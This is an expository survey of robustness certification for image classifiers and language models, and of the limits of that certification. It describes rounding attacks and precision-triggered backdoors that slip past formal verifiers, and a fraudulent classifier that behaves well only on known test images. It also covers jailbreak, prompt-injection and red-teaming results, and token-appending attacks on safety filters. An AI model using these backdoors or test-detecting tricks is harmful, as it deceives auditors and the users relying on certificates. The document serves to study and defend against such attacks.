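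Murray then changed the weights of the MNIST network by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and having the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes nearly cancel, and the Lipschitz bound stays the same. But single-precision numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes much of the signal. The altered network kept 98.33% test accuracy, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the running network classified differently. The same change produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certified images.

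Randomized smoothing has a different weakness. Its proof relies on the noisy copies of two nearby images overlapping heavily, so that the vote at one image limits what the vote at the other can be. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, Voráček and Hein (2022) showed that rounding can leave almost no overlap. Their simplest base classifier takes one number x, subtracts a = 210/255, adds it back and returns "yes" if the result is exactly x. Exact arithmetic would always give "yes", but on a computer the classifier returns "yes" for practically all noisy copies of 210/255 and only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The standard procedure certifies "yes" at 210/255 with a radius of at least 1.26, although the majority vote at 0, only 0.82 away, is "no".

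They extended the idea to a two-class version of CIFAR-10. One of their classifiers has 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test images at an l2 radius of 3, yet each of those images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity added backdoors to an MNIST network that switch on when the computer uses a particular precision or order of operations. On a graphics processor, one backdoored version had 0.11% accuracy when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. The researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the three order backdoors, though none of the eight computing environments tested triggered that order backdoor.

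Rounding is therefore a small risk for someone who trains a network honestly and certifies it at the usual perturbation budgets, but a serious risk for someone who relies on the certificate to decide whether to accept a network from a supplier they don't trust.

### Repairs and what they cost

Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger budget than the one claimed, such as 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999, doesn't reliably account for numerical error. The error isn't guaranteed to be smaller than the added margin, and a hostile designer can make the error larger. Exact arithmetic in the verifier isn't enough either, because the deployed network would also have to compute exactly.

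A sounder approach is to include the rounding in the proof. Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the real-number network and adds a term D, which bounds how much rounding can change the gap between the top score and any other score, at the certified input and everywhere else in the ball. The certifier approves an input only if

gap > L·ε + D

for every competing class. If the gap is 1.0 and L·ε is 0.9, the ordinary check passes. With D = 0.05 the stricter one passes too, but with D = 0.2 it fails. D can be smaller if the developer runs the network in double precision before release and measures the actual rounding errors.

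| Network | Certified accuracy, rounding ignored | Rounding covered | Rounding covered, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters, 47 classes) | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The check takes 2 to 17 milliseconds per image on a laptop, so its main drawback is the certificates it loses. Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the images having many values and the radius being small compared with an image's overall size. The loss disappears in double precision, but the method certifies nothing in half precision, which uses 16 bits per number. It also doesn't yet cover hardware that merges several operations into one.

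For smoothing on images, the repair can add almost no computing time. Voráček and Hein round each noisy pixel to a fixed grid of brightness levels before passing it to the network. They then draw the rounded values directly, using random whole numbers and a table of exactly computed probabilities. If all images share the same noise samples, certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 9.87 seconds, compared with 9.82 for the standard procedure. Drawing fresh noise for each image raises this to 31.7 seconds. Certified accuracy hardly changes. In the example with 210/255, the certified radius falls to 0.6, short of the conflicting point.

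Another repair uses interval arithmetic that rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) propose it in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, after finding adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear models and of a network checked by a leading verifier. But Szász and colleagues prove that such intervals can miss the network's actual output if the computer running it adds numbers in a different order from the verifier. Graphics processors often don't keep to a fixed order. Szász and colleagues conclude that a practical verifier will have to make strong assumptions about the machine that runs the network.

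Jia and Rinard also suggest designing networks to avoid the problem. If every activation is a multiple of one step size and every weight a multiple of another, each exact result is a multiple of the product of the two step sizes. As long as the computer's error is less than half that product, rounding to the nearest multiple restores the exact result. However, researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

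Until designs like this are common, a certificate meant to support a safety claim should specify the numerical precision, software library, hardware and batch size as well as the norm and the budget. Published certified accuracies rarely come with these implementation details.

### Certificates for wrong answers and altered inputs

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model puts in a different class. Cullen and colleagues object to the common description of it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because a certificate can also apply to an input that the model already misclassifies.

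Suppose the input is a single number, and the model answers "cat" below 1 and "dog" above it. An attacker takes a cat at 0 and moves it to 1.8. The class boundary is now 0.8 away, so an exact verifier certifies "dog" with a radius of 0.8. The proof is valid, but the certified answer is wrong because of the attack.

Their extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input. It answers at random, giving one class 75% of the time whatever the image shows. Under randomized smoothing with noise σ, the certified radius at every input is

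R = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.67σ

A smoothed classifier that gives the same answer for every input can have a certified radius of 0.34 at σ = 0.5, whether the input is a cat, a truck or pure noise. These certificates are all true but useless. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the classifier's certified accuracy of 10% would reveal the problem. Someone who looked only at the certificates for individual inputs would not notice it.

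Mangal and colleagues prove that if a model answers only when it can certify the input at radius ε, no input it answers is an adversarial example. This is compatible with the position above, though the two seem opposed, because the theorem limits the attacker to changes of size ε. In the cat example, the attacker moved the input by 1.8, but the certified radius was only 0.8. In general, if an input has a certified radius r, either the model would have given the unaltered original the same answer, or the original is more than r away.

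A user who has independent reasons to believe that the attacker can't exceed ε learns from a certificate that the attack did not change the model's answer. This is useful information, so Cullen and colleagues go too far when they argue that the only reliable, actionable information a certification method currently provides is the absence of a certificate. The user still doesn't learn whether the answer is correct, since the model may have misclassified the original input too. A user with no such limit on the attacker learns much less.

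Certificates can also help attackers. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Et Tu Certifications* that an attack with access to a model's certificates found the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks, and cut the median perturbation size by more than 10%. The perturbations all reach outside the certified radius, so they don't refute any certificate. The paper advises treating certificates and vote shares as highly confidential. Secrecy offers little protection against an attacker who has the whole model and can compute the certificates, but it makes more sense for a service that would otherwise return a radius with every answer.

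### Three uses of certification and what 60% means

"Certified" can refer to three stages of a model's life cycle, and only one of them produces a statement about the input a user has just submitted.

| Stage | What the certifier does | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| training | its bounds enter the loss that training minimises | a model that is easier to certify, but no guarantee yet |
| testing before release | it counts the test inputs that are both correct and certified | an estimate for the average new input |
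| use | it checks each new input, and the model can decline to answer | a guarantee that this answer is stable, but not that it is right |

Suppose a developer reports 60% certified accuracy on 10,000 test images. If new inputs come from the same source, a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) implies with 99% confidence that the true share is at least 58.5%. There is therefore roughly a 60% chance that the model classifies a randomly chosen new input correctly and provably continues to do so under any perturbation within the budget. The figure doesn't show whether a particular input is in the 60% or the 40%.

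Running the certifier on that input helps, but to interpret the result the user also needs to know the model's clean accuracy and the share of inputs it certifies with the wrong answer. Suppose these are 75% and 2%.

| Result of the check | Share of inputs | Share of these that the model classifies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| certified | 62% | 60/62 ≈ 97% |
| not certified | 38% | 15/38 ≈ 39% |

These shares apply to unaltered inputs. An attacker who can choose which input to alter will pick one without a certificate, which takes only two or three random draws to find.

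Under attack, the run-time check can also fail more often than the test-set figure indicates, because the certifier checks the altered input, not the original. If the original is robust up to ε and the attacker moves it by ε, the altered input may lie next to a class boundary and fail the check. An answer is guaranteed only if the original is robust up to 2ε. Otherwise the attacker can force the model to decline, though she still can't make it give a certified answer that differs from the original one.

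Only some certifiers are fast enough for this purpose. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2021 competition in which leading verifiers needed up to five minutes per input to settle at most 80% of the cases on a small adversarially trained network. They consider smoothing too slow as well, and favour Lipschitz-bounded networks, which are much quicker to check.

The 60% also depends on the test images being like those in use. As the previous section described, ordinary accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 points or more on a new, carefully matched test set. A proof about each test image can't prevent such a drop. Cullen and colleagues add that a radius means little until someone relates it to the data. For example, a radius of 2 around a sample might contain every other sample in one dataset and none in another.

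### A certified classifier inside a vehicle

A classifier's answers affect safety only through what the rest of the system does with them. Mangal and colleagues say relatively little research has explored whether a robust model makes the larger system safe. They use two studies of vision-based systems as evidence that it can.

*Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2022), by Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, describes a method that runs a robustness check on each input to a perception network, then measures the network's error rates separately for inputs that pass and inputs that fail. Those rates go into a Markov model, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. A program then searches for a controller that provably meets the safety requirements within that model. In one simulated application, a car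 shares control with a driver and has to keep the driver attentive.

An invented example shows how a robustness check can be used in such a proof. Suppose a car uses a camera model to detect obstacles. Of the ordinary images that show an obstacle, 90% pass the check, and the model misses the obstacle in 1% of these. The other 10% fail the check, and the model misses the obstacle in 20% of them. Overall, the model misses the obstacle in 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9% of the images. If the car brakes whenever an image fails the check, it overlooks the obstacle in only 0.9 × 1% = 0.9% of the images.

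Suppose the car gets three looks at each obstacle before it is too late to stop. If the errors are independent, the probability that it misses the obstacle all three times is 0.009³, or less than one in a million. But if the errors have a common cause, such as a smear on the lens, the probability can be as high as 0.9%. The proof may be correct in both cases, but the probabilities differ by a factor of more than 10,000 depending on whether the errors are assumed to be independent.

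This calculation doesn't involve an attacker. It treats a passing check as a sign that the model is probably right, since, as Mangal and colleagues note, models trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on inputs where they are robust. An attacker limited to ε can't make the model miss an obstacle it would have seen in the original image and still pass the check. But she may be able to alter an image the model already gets wrong so that the check passes. This can raise the car's rate of overlooked obstacles for a single look from 0.9% to at most 2.9%. She may also be able to make the car brake whenever she likes, which is itself dangerous on a motorway.

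The evidence from real systems is thin. Mangal and his co-author Păsăreanu, who both also worked on the study by Calinescu and colleagues, base their general conclusion on the observations that more accurate perception permits stronger system proofs and that robustness correlates with accuracy. This correlation does not establish that making a model more robust makes the vehicle safer. Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy, and in the example above a higher ordinary miss rate would weaken the guarantee.

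### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to prove much more than the stability of a label. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that each have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

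A robustness certificate is a very small case of this scheme. Its world model is that someone adds a perturbation of at most ε to the input, its specification is that the label stays the same, and its verifier is one of the algorithms described earlier. The world model and the specification each take one line, but verification is still hard for large networks.

The main objection is that harm is much harder to define than a norm ball. Even the much simpler idea that two images look alike to a person has no exact definition, as the previous section described. A specification of harm would have to cover injury, deception, loss of property and much else, and a world model would have to predict how people respond. The AI system could still be dangerous even if the proof were correct, because the specification omitted something or the world model was inaccurate.

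The objection is weaker for narrow tasks. "Two aircraft never come within 150 metres of each other" is an exact statement, and engineers have good models of how aircraft move. A proof of it would be valuable even if nobody ever defines harm in general. But the proof would still depend on the sensors, other pilots' behaviour and the flight computer's arithmetic, and a few rounding errors can refute a certificate, as they did with those above.

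### What laws and standards ask

In 2022 Voráček and Hein, citing a 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, expected regulators to require robustness certificates for safety-critical classifiers. The Act as adopted doesn't require them. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, these systems must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model fail. The article specifies no norm, perturbation budget or minimum score.

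These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

Two other documents, both voluntary, provide methods and vocabulary. The second part of ISO/IEC 24029, an international standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, but lets the user decide how much robustness is enough. NIST AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks on machine learning and known ways to mitigate them.

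The lack of a fixed threshold is defensible because the right perturbation set depends on the use, but it also allows certificates that satisfy an auditor without protecting anyone. Voráček and Hein compare this danger to the diesel scandal, in which car makers built engines that detected laboratory tests and ran cleaner during them. A company could combine an ordinary image network with the pair's fraudulent classifier, which would take over only near images from a known test set. An agency that ran the standard smoothing procedure on those images would find excellent certified robustness, but the ordinary network would handle customers' images. Keeping the test images secret or using the repaired procedure would prevent this particular fraud.

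Cullen and colleagues point out that general standards for security and AI risk treat governance as continuous monitoring. They expect some smaller organisations to satisfy their auditors simply by recording certificates, and they worry that a deployer who believes a model is "guaranteed" will see no need for other protection.

### The case for a partial guarantee

Cullen and colleagues concede that a partial guarantee is better than none. A certificate rules out every attack within the set, including those that nobody has invented yet. Most safety measures in other fields are partial too, and people accept seat belts even though they don't prevent fires.

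Critics also object to how researchers present certificates. "Certified robust" suggests to a non-specialist that the model is secure. It would be more accurate to say that, on a given processor in single precision, the model's answer for a given image stays the same under any change of l2 length up to 0.3. With that description, a safety engineer working on a car can stop testing small changes around that image and spend her time on the camera, the road conditions and what the car does when the model is wrong.

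A partial guarantee can still make a system less safe if the developer gives up too much clean accuracy for it, or uses a smaller network than the task needs. The break-even formula in the previous section applies here too, so the developer needs to know how often anyone attacks the system within the certified set.

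## Language models: claims without a natural perturbation set

The claims described so far are about whether a model's answer stays correct when someone slightly changes a given input. This suits an image classifier, which should still label a picture of a cat as a cat after a small change. A large language model, which writes text in reply to a prompt, should also never produce certain outputs, such as instructions for making a weapon, whatever the user types.

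Rando and colleagues, whose position paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describe this as a safety property that is independent of the input. The two requirements are

classifier: f(x + δ) = y for every test input x with label y, and every δ in Δ

language model: f(x) ∉ B for every prompt x

where B is the set of forbidden outputs. The classifier's requirement needs a limit on δ because anyone can get the answer "dog" by submitting a picture of a dog. No prompt makes a forbidden output correct, so there is no reason to keep the attacker near any starting prompt, and the language model's requirement has no budget. It also leaves nothing to average. A classifier can be robust on 75% of its test images, but one successful prompt refutes the claim about the language model, and other people can reuse that prompt.

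### Searching through text

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different sequences of 20 tokens, so nobody can try them all.

Searching over tokens is hard partly because they can't be changed gradually. When pixel values are changed, the gradient shows which small step to take next, but it is a much poorer guide to which token to try. The number of candidates alone doesn't explain the difficulty, because PGD searches a very large set of images well. At the usual budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, altered versions.

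Attacks on language models give looser upper bounds on robustness than attacks on image models do. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues report in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) that automated attacks typically succeed much less than 100% of the time even on undefended models, and that people still find better attacks by hand. In image research, an attack that fails with no limit on the perturbation is a sign of a faulty test. With language models, such an attack may fail on any model, so its failure is only weak evidence that the test is faulty.

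### "Harmful" has no exact definition

No program can check whether a reply is harmful as exactly as it can check whether a classifier's answer matches a label. Early studies searched replies for set phrases. Most studies now use another language model as a judge, but Schwinn and colleagues cite work in which such judges were often only slightly more accurate than guessing.

Small errors by the judge can greatly distort the measured attack success rate. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 2% of attacks. If the judge recognises 90% of harmful replies but also flags 5% of harmless ones, the measured rate will be 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Judge errors can also make a defence look better than it is. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence whose output filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly, even if it lets through every harmful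 reply the judge misses.

Even a perfect judge of harmful outputs wouldn't settle what counts as an attack. If a user pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the user learns nothing new. The requirement that the model's output f(x) never fall in the harmful set B is too strict for such cases, and researchers have no agreed way to exclude them.

### Seven difficulties in six research areas

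Rando and colleagues argue that since the field turned to language models, its problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They mark which difficulties each research area faces:

| Research area | Defining success | Bounding attacks | Delimiting data | Finding attacks | Principled defences | Measuring harm and usefulness | Reproducing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jailbreaks (prompts that get past safeguards) | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
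| models that resist harmful retraining | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| poisoning and backdoors (corrupted training data) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| prompt injection (instructions planted in material the model reads) | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| membership inference (finding out whether a text was in the training data) | yes | – | yes | – | – | – | yes |
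| unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |

Unlearning used to have an exact goal, to make a model indistinguishable from one that had never been trained on a particular data point. For language models, it usually means removing a whole topic, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, while keeping ordinary biology. Results are hard to reproduce because companies update many leading models without notice, so a published test may have used a version that no longer exists.

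Rando and colleagues also respond to the more optimistic view that norm balls were always a toy problem and that researchers have finally moved on to the real one. They agree that demonstrating real attacks is valuable when the harm is clear, but they see little hope of solving vaguely defined problems if the field can't solve precisely defined ones.

Others argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take so many forms that it is hard to define what the model must never output, or to test that it never does. The argument still has merit, because a separate program can often check a reply for forbidden content without knowing the prompt, whereas nobody can check the answer "cat" without looking at the image. Schwinn and colleagues see this as a new opportunity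 for defenders and cite strong results from filters on inputs and outputs. Such a filter still needs a working definition of harm, and it may itself be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Companies increasingly use several safeguards together, and perhaps a low chance of failure is good enough. Rando and colleagues accept that layering them protects users, but warn that complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. They also accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see barely any progress in the worst case, since most models still produce harmful output under some attack.

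### Narrower tests with exact answers

Schwinn and colleagues make similar complaints and propose splitting the problem up. A single score often depends on both a model's robustness and which behaviour its developers intended. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it, so a low score may reflect a design choice rather than weakness under attack.

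They recommend tests that a simple program can score, such as whether a reply contains a slur. They also suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The experimenter then knows that a successful prompt exists, so an attack that doesn't get the key has missed it, and nobody has to judge whether a reply is harmful. This gives language model researchers the check that image researchers get by removing the limit on the perturbation.

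Simplified tests have the same drawback as norm balls. Schwinn and colleagues concede that such tests can miss weaknesses that appear only in a complete system with filters and monitoring, and that people have found some important weaknesses only by studying real models directly. A good attack on the key-withholding model would still help measure other models, even if a good defence of it proved little about safety.

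### Perturbation sets for text

Some researchers keep the older form of claim and define a ball for text. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), defines the ball around a text x as all texts x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and lists three choices for the distance d.

| Distance | What it measures | Typical budget |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming | number of replaced tokens, for texts of equal length | 1 to 5 |
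| Levenshtein, or edit distance | fewest insertions, deletions and replacements | 1 to 10 |
| semantic | difference in direction between the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning | 0.05 to 0.2 |

The number of tokens changed is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Deleting "not" from "do not delete the file" is a single edit that reverses the instruction, while a faithful paraphrase can change every word. Semantic distance is closer to what people care about, but it depends on the model that computes the embeddings, much as learned image distances depend on a second network. Maloyan advises researchers to keep that model fixed or report how much the choice affects the result.

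*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites several certificates for text. One from 2020 covers replacing words with synonyms from a fixed list. Another, from 2023, covers edit distance and uses random deletions where randomized smoothing uses noise. These perturbation sets suit an attacker who must leave most of the input unchanged, such as a malware author who can change only a small part of a program. They are a poor fit for jailbreaks, because the attacker doesn't have to hide the change and may add more text than the original request contained.

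Researchers can use norms and gradients again when they work with embeddings inside the model. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, tested an attacker who can insert vectors of her choice in place of ordinary token embeddings. Without a limit, these vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the normal length, so the researchers also ran tests that capped them at the average length of a normal embedding. The cap limits the size of the inserted vectors, not the distance from an original prompt. Ordinary users can't set these vectors, so the test is mainly useful as a rough guide to what a much stronger attacker could do.

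### A score for generated text

For a system with a fixed set of answers, such as a language model that grades other models' replies, Maloyan defines robustness as the expected share of inputs whose answer is constant over the ball:

R_class(h) = Eₓ [ 1 − max over x′ in the ball of 1{h(x) ≠ h(x′)} ]

The term 1{…} is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. R_class is therefore local robustness under the prediction-change definition, and it does not depend on whether the grades are right. Maloyan's thesis proves that vulnerability to attacks inside the ball is at most 1 − R_class. For jailbreaks and prompt injection, which can fall outside the ball, it proposes only a formula fitted to measured attacks.

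Free text has no fixed set of answers, so Maloyan compares probabilities. The model first writes a reply to the original prompt x. At each position t in that reply, the tester computes the model's probabilities for the next token under the original prompt and under the altered one, using the same reply so far in both cases. The Jensen–Shannon divergence D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. For a reply of T tokens, the score is

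R_stab(f) = Eₓ [ 1 − max over x′ in the ball of (1/T) · Σₜ D( pₜ(·|x), pₜ(·|x′) ) ]

The average divergence can be small even when the most important token changes. Suppose the original reply is a refusal of 100 tokens, and an altered prompt changes the first token from an almost certain "Sorry" to an almost certain "Sure". The procedure still feeds "Sorry" back to the model, so the other 99 positions may hardly differ. The average divergence is then about 0.01 and the score for this prompt is 0.99, although in real use the model would have complied. Maloyan notes that the score depends on the chosen reply and the comparison procedure, but a high score wouldn't support a safety claim even if everyone used the same reply and procedure.

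### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues devised a certificate that uses the one-sided nature of the safety requirement. Their method, erase-and-check, puts a safety filter in front of the language model. The filter is a classifier that labels a text harmful or safe. In the simplest version, the attacker takes a harmful prompt P and adds up to d tokens at the end. The defence then works as follows:

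1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter on the rest, repeating this until d tokens are gone.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any of these texts, and safe otherwise.

Suppose the harmful prompt is "Write a scam email", the attacker adds three tokens, shown here as squares, and d is 5.

| Tokens removed | Text given to the filter | Filter's label |
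|---|---|---|
| 0 | Write a scam email □ □ □ | safe |
| 1 | Write a scam email □ □ | safe |
| 2 | Write a scam email □ | safe |
| 3 | Write a scam email | harmful |
| 4 | Write a scam | safe |
| 5 | Write a | safe |

The added tokens fool the filter at first, but after three removals it receives the original request. If it flags that request on its own, erase-and-check flags the attacked prompt whatever the three tokens are. For a filter with some randomness, the guarantee is

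P( erase-and-check flags P + α ) ≥ P( filter flags P ), for every α of at most d tokens

With d = 20, 21 runs of the filter cover all 10⁹⁴ possible endings.

Measuring certified accuracy requires no attacks, because it equals the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues instructed Llama 2, a general language model, to act as a filter, and it recognised 92% of 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller network trained for the task, recognised all 120 in its test set. These figures hold for any d, whereas an image model's certified accuracy falls as the budget grows.

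The guarantee covers only tokens added to a prompt P that the filter already recognises as harmful, so it doesn't apply to the 8% of prompts that Llama 2 misses. Even a perfect score on 120 prompts is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2.5%, at 95% confidence. The test prompts were also short, direct requests of 8 to 33 tokens. Someone who words a request differently starts from another P, which the filter may not recognise. Certified accuracy doesn't count false alarms, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100%.

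The figures for safe prompts are therefore just as important, and no proof guarantees them. The method blocks a harmless prompt if it wrongly flags even one of the shortened versions. With up to 20 tokens removed, it labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, whose training data included shortened safe prompts.

The check takes much more computation against stronger attackers. The table is based on a harmful prompt of 16 tokens, about the average in the study, with up to 20 tokens added.

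| Where the attacker may add tokens | Possible attacked prompts, roughly | Shortened texts to check |
|---|---|---|
| at the end | 10⁹⁴ | 20 |
| in one block anywhere | 10⁹⁵ | 530 |
| scattered anywhere | 10¹⁰⁴ | 55 billion |

If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts, independently each time, it would block about 2% of safe prompts in the first case and 41% in the second. Errors on similar texts tend to occur together, so the increase is smaller in practice. For scattered tokens, computing time is the main limit. Even with DistilBERT, checking a safe prompt took 0.32 seconds when the method removed up to two tokens and 28 seconds when it removed up to six.

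A majority vote over the shortened texts, as in smoothing, could certify at most d/2 added tokens. Erase-and-check can reject a prompt when just one shortened text is flagged, because it guards against only one kind of error, a harmful prompt passing as safe. Kumar and colleagues argue that nobody would attack a safe prompt to get it blocked. This is reasonable for a user's own prompt, but less so when a third party can plant text in a document the model reads.

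### Attack success rates

Most claims about language models have no proof behind them and state no perturbation set. They usually take one of these forms:

| Claim | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| success rate on a fixed list of attacks | the requests, the attacks and the share that worked | attacks not on the list, including any designed for this model |
| expert red-teaming, in which people try to break the model | the effort they made and what they found | which prompts they covered, and how later attackers compare |
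| more reasoning before each answer | how success changes with computing time | a budget within which the model is safe, and often what the attacker can see |

An average over a list can look much better than the worst case. Zaremba and colleagues tested 60 forbidden requests with 35 known attacks. If exactly one of the 35 attacks worked for each request, the average success rate would be 2.9%, but an attacker who knew which one to use would succeed every time. Their score reduces this problem by counting only the worst 10% of the replies to each request. Maloyan uses the maximum instead:

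1 − max over x in the list of P( harmful reply to x )

Either score is only an upper limit on robustness, because an attacker can try inputs that aren't on the list. The number of attempts also matters, since most language models generate text partly at random. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries. A paper should therefore report the number of tries with a success rate, just as it should report the perturbation budget with robust accuracy.

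In the same thesis, using a committee of seven models as a grader, instead of one particular small model, cut the attack success rate from 73.8% to 19.3%. Success is easy to define here because an attack succeeds if it changes the grader's verdict. With 200 prompts per model, the lower figure has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. That figure supports a claim about determined attackers only if the attack was designed for the whole committee.

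### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers can invent attacks that aren't on any list, so their work is the closest equivalent to the adaptive attacks used on image defences. In the study by Zaremba and colleagues, forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers set five levels of reasoning and hid the level from the red-teamers, who worked at each level until they had 20 successful prompts. The researchers then tested each level with the 80 successful prompts from the other four.

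| Level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level took about twice as many attempts as the lowest. With 20 successes per level, each average is uncertain by roughly a fifth, so the three middle levels can't be distinguished. The red-teamers succeeded at every level, so the figures measure how many attempts an attack takes, not whether one exists.

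A claim based on hours of testing has similar gaps. Suppose experts attack a model for 1,000 hours without success. If successes come at a steady average rate, we can be 95% confident that the rate is no more than about three per 1,000 hours. Members of the public who together made 10,000 hours of equally skilled attempts a day could still have up to about 30 successes a day. The hours are also hard to interpret without knowing how skilled the experts were, what access they had to the model and which topics they tried.

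### More reasoning at run time

Zaremba and colleagues proposed that longer reasoning can be a defence. They tested o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, without adversarial training. In many tests, the attacker controlled a passage that the model was told to ignore, and tried to make it give a wrong answer, such as 42, to a sum. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. On some tasks it rose first, apparently because a model with very little computing time couldn't follow the attacker's instructions either.

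The results were much weaker for requests that might be harmful. An automated attacker that could reword the request kept succeeding within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity, because the reworded request often no longer broke the model's rules but the grader still counted the reply as a failure. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but it can't determine what counts as harmful when the rules don't define it.

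The benefit also depends on the attacker not seeing the model's intermediate reasoning steps, an assumption the original claim didn't state. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that more reasoning also made smaller open models more robust when these steps were hidden, but consistently made them less robust when the attacker could see the steps. They add that hiding the steps doesn't remove the risk, for instance when a model uses outside tools while it reasons.

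*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (October 2025) proposes that extra reasoning protects a model more when the attacked input resembles its training data. In tests with white-box attacks on images, extra reasoning helped most in models that were already robust, for example through adversarial training. Less robust models also benefited once the researchers reduced the perturbation budget. Claims about the effect of reasoning time therefore still need to state a perturbation budget, at least for images.
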